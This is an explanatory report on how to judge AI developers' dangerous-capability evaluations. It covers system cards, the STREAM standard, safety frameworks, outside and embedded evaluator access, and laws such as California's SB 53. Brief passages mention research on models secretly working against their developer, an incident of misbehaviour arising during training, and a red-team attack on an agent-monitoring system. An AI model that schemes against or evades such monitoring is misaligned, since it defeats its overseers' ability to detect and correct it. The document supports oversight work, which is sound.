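| Which checkpoint did the developer test? | The version it released, some earlier checkpoints and a variant that doesn't refuse | "An early version", or only the model with every safeguard on |
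| How did it elicit the model's abilities? | It describes the prompts, tools, token budget and any fine-tuning, and shows whether more tokens would still help | "Standard prompting", or one small budget |
| On which tasks? | It names a route to harm and gives a sample question and experts' scores in the same format | The name of a test and a percentage |
| How many attempts? | It gives the number of tasks, the attempts at each and a margin of error | A single score, or the best of an unstated number of runs |
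| What result would have triggered action? | A level it chose before testing, and what it would then have done | A judgment on "all the evidence" after the results came in |
| Who checked it? | A named outside group that chose its own tests, describes its access and can publish without approval | "External experts", whose findings the company summarises |
| What changed between test and release? | It lists later training, tools and safeguards, and repeats the tests they could affect | It tested weeks before release and doesn't mention changes |

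Weak answers to the first four questions undermine a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability more than a claim that it has one, because a model's failure in a careless test is much weaker evidence than its success.

### The questions applied to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's September 2026 system card for Astra gives two scores for each of the four biology tests described earlier. The second score counts every refusal as a success. If the first counts refusals as failures, the difference between the two is the share of questions Astra refused, which was 4% on errors in published protocols, 7% on virology troubleshooting, 15% on errors in unpublished protocols and 27% on hands-on knowledge.

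Astra scored 63% on the hands-on test, well below the 80% that suggests High capability. But it refused to answer 27% of the questions and got about 86% of the others right. If it had done as well on the refused questions, it would have passed 80%. Those questions may have been harder, but the 63% doesn't show that Astra falls short of High capability.

OpenAI's cyber tests give stronger answers. The company elicited capabilities much more thoroughly and disclosed that Astra may have memorized some of the old software flaws included in *ExploitBench*.

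The number of attempts matters most for results near a limit. Astra scored 0.528 on the virus-shell test, fairly close to the warning level of 0.600, and a reader needs the margin of error to know whether that gap could be due to chance. Similarly, a model that could solve 35% of challenges like Irregular's seven hardest would still fail all seven, as Astra did, about 5% of the time.

OpenAI published a level for each biology test, so anyone can see that Astra passed two of the four High levels outright. The company treated Astra as High.

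Two outside groups tested Astra, and neither endorsed it without reservation. Apollo Research discounted its own reassuring results about Astra's behaviour, and an evaluator willing to do that deserves more trust.

OpenAI's main change before release was to strengthen Astra's safeguards, which don't remove the skill from the model's weights. The capability tests therefore help a reader judge what someone who stole the weights could do, but judging what a customer could do requires separate tests of the safeguards.

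### What published reports leave out

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, turned questions like these into a formal reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups:

- the threat each test is relevant to;
- how the evaluators built and graded the test;
- elicitation;
- the model's results and their uncertainty;
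- human or other scores for comparison;
- how the company interpreted the results.

A company can satisfy each STREAM criterion fully, partly or not at all. It may leave out a sensitive detail if an independent group that has seen the detail vouches for it in the report. STREAM measures how well a company describes its tests, so a poor test can still score well if the company describes it clearly.

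In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, three of the standard's developers, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), then applied it to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They scored most of the tests twice, independently, then settled disagreements and invited the companies to object. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one o3 test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best-reported test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. No company gave an example question or full details of its elicitation, and none stated concretely what results would have changed its conclusion.

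These gaps can mislead readers. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test that asked them to pick one correct answer. When the test's makers asked for every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had hidden the improvement. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues compared it with experts and found that the model beat them on three of six tests and was roughly level on the others, although one of the expert scores came from a harder format.

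The review covers only three reports from spring 2025, which were among the most detailed at the time. Reed and colleagues have the impression that reporting has become more detailed.

### Declaring the assumptions behind a test

A company could meet every STREAM criterion and still be wrong about its model if its tests rested on a false assumption. Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify these assumptions, and have outside experts review them. To claim that an existing model lacks dangerous capabilities, a developer has to assume that:

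1. it has considered every relevant route to harm;
2. a model that fails the proxy tasks can't do the dangerous task either;
3. its evaluators have drawn out enough of the model's ability.

A developer that relies on early warnings to keep *future* models safe makes seven assumptions:

1. it has considered every route to harm that the next models could open;
2. its proxy tasks measure the precursors, which are the abilities it expects to appear before the dangerous one;
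3. the dangerous capability can't appear without those precursors;
4. its evaluators have fully drawn out the precursors;
5. the gap between precursor and danger is wide enough, and tests frequent enough, for it to stop in time;
6. it is tracking everything that makes models more capable, including data and algorithms as well as computation;
7. its forecasts are accurate enough.

If a developer is 90% sure of each of these seven, and they are independent, the chance that all of them hold is only 48%.

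Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify the first list for misuse, but see no clear way to justify it for a model acting alone. In their view, regulators should halt development if a developer can't show that its assumptions are very likely to hold. They believe many of the assumptions can't be justified today, so a government that applied this rule now would probably stop much frontier development. The government could instead require the declarations without automatically halting development, which would at least show readers where a claim is weakest.

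Safety engineers also object to AI developers arguing at release that tests found no problem. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out that engineers consider an aircraft safe because of careful decisions throughout its design, not because it didn't crash in tests. They want AI developers to document choices such as which data to remove in training instead. This would give readers better evidence, but AI developers know much less than aircraft engineers about how each choice affects the result, so they will have to rely heavily on tests for some time.

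### What companies have promised

A company's safety framework sets out what it has promised to do about dangerous results in general, while a system card covers only one model. The 2025 assessment *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The reviewers published quotations and reasons for all 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The last column below shows what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found at any of the 12.

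| Area | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Most companies scored near zero on looking for previously unknown risks, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. Many companies also used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" about important steps such as pausing development, which makes it hard to tell whether a company has broken a commitment.

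The reviewers scored written commitments, so a company may do more or less in practice than its score suggests. The comparison with mature industries is also demanding. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their frameworks, so their scores may no longer apply.

### How much outside evaluators can see

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, evaluators can only send prompts and read the output. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities. White-box access includes the activations and the ability to fine-tune. Outside evaluators have usually had black-box access and little time; AISI and Apollo Research, for example, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

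Outside testers' access has improved in some cases. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, the raw chain of thought, and a version of the model without the usual safeguards. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers of o3 had received early checkpoints as well as the final release candidates.

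Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's, could look for such behaviour while it forms.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early trials. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. When METR and Redwood Research later investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, they couldn't query the model involved. In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also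 provide employee-like access.

### Progress on the September promises

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly dispute these redactions without revealing what they cover. OpenAI announced its first arrangements of this kind on 16 November.

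| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Important terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Can publish without approval, subject to redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Accenture's Faculty at Anthropic | Model evaluations, adversarial tests and whether models behave as intended | Anthropic pays for the work |
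| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether it would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | Can sample the run's relevant checkpoints |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

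The OpenAI assessments mostly concern propensity and safeguards. They may show whether the company would notice misbehaviour, but they provide little evidence about whether a model can help make a weapon. SecureBio's review addresses that question more directly, though SecureBio had less freedom to publish.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the four assessors but argues that they have less access than Altman promised. In an NPR report, reposted by Head Topics as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for such work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to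 deepen the arrangements.

Apollo can't publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Such statements are useful to readers because a report with several refusals on one subject supports much less confidence on that subject.

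Money and commercial ties can also compromise an evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they examine. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture, an evaluator, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and that other evaluators have published an open letter against such ties. Accenture's findings could still be right, but a favourable report from a business partner is weaker evidence than one from a group with nothing to gain.

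### Reasons for withholding details

Companies have some good reasons for secrecy, and most of them have a partial remedy.

- **Misuse.** A detailed account of a weapons test could help an attacker. The company can redact the dangerous part and have an independent group confirm that it doesn't change the conclusion.
- **Spoiled tests.** If a company publishes its questions, later models may learn the answers in training. Reed and colleagues reply that a single example carries much less risk than the whole test.
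- **Trade secrets.** Evaluators may see valuable training methods and later work for a rival. Companies can supervise them on site, limit what they take away and require a waiting period before they join a competitor.
- **Staff time.** Outside reviews distract researchers from other work. Standard contracts and a single contact person reduce the cost.
- **Unfixed flaws.** OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports, include time to fix findings before publication. This is sensible if attackers could use the finding, but without a deadline a company could delay bad news indefinitely.

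Trade secrets are the hardest case, because the data and rewards a company most wants to hide may also explain where a dangerous capability came from. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues recommend, as a minimum, detailed public reports at least every three months. The evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction matters to the conclusions. Readers would then at least know whether someone independent had seen the evidence withheld from them.

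### What the law requires

| Place and law | Date | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| European Union, AI Act | Duties since 2 August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Those that sign the Code of Practice give the EU's AI Office their safety frameworks and model reports, and have independent evaluators test their models, with some exceptions |
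| California, SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers internal use, summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and report serious incidents to the state |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Large developers must publish their safety framework and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 2026 law | Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they use outside evaluators, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply |

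The public sees only part of this information because European developers send their model reports to regulators. California requires companies to disclose how involved outside evaluators were in their risk assessments, so a reader can check the answer to the sixth question against that disclosure.

California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but it is unclear what counts as a violation. An Illinois auditor will face a similar difficulty, since it is hard to show that a company failed to do something it had promised to do only "as appropriate". An auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, but would need much of the evidence in the first table to judge whether those tests could have found a dangerous capability.
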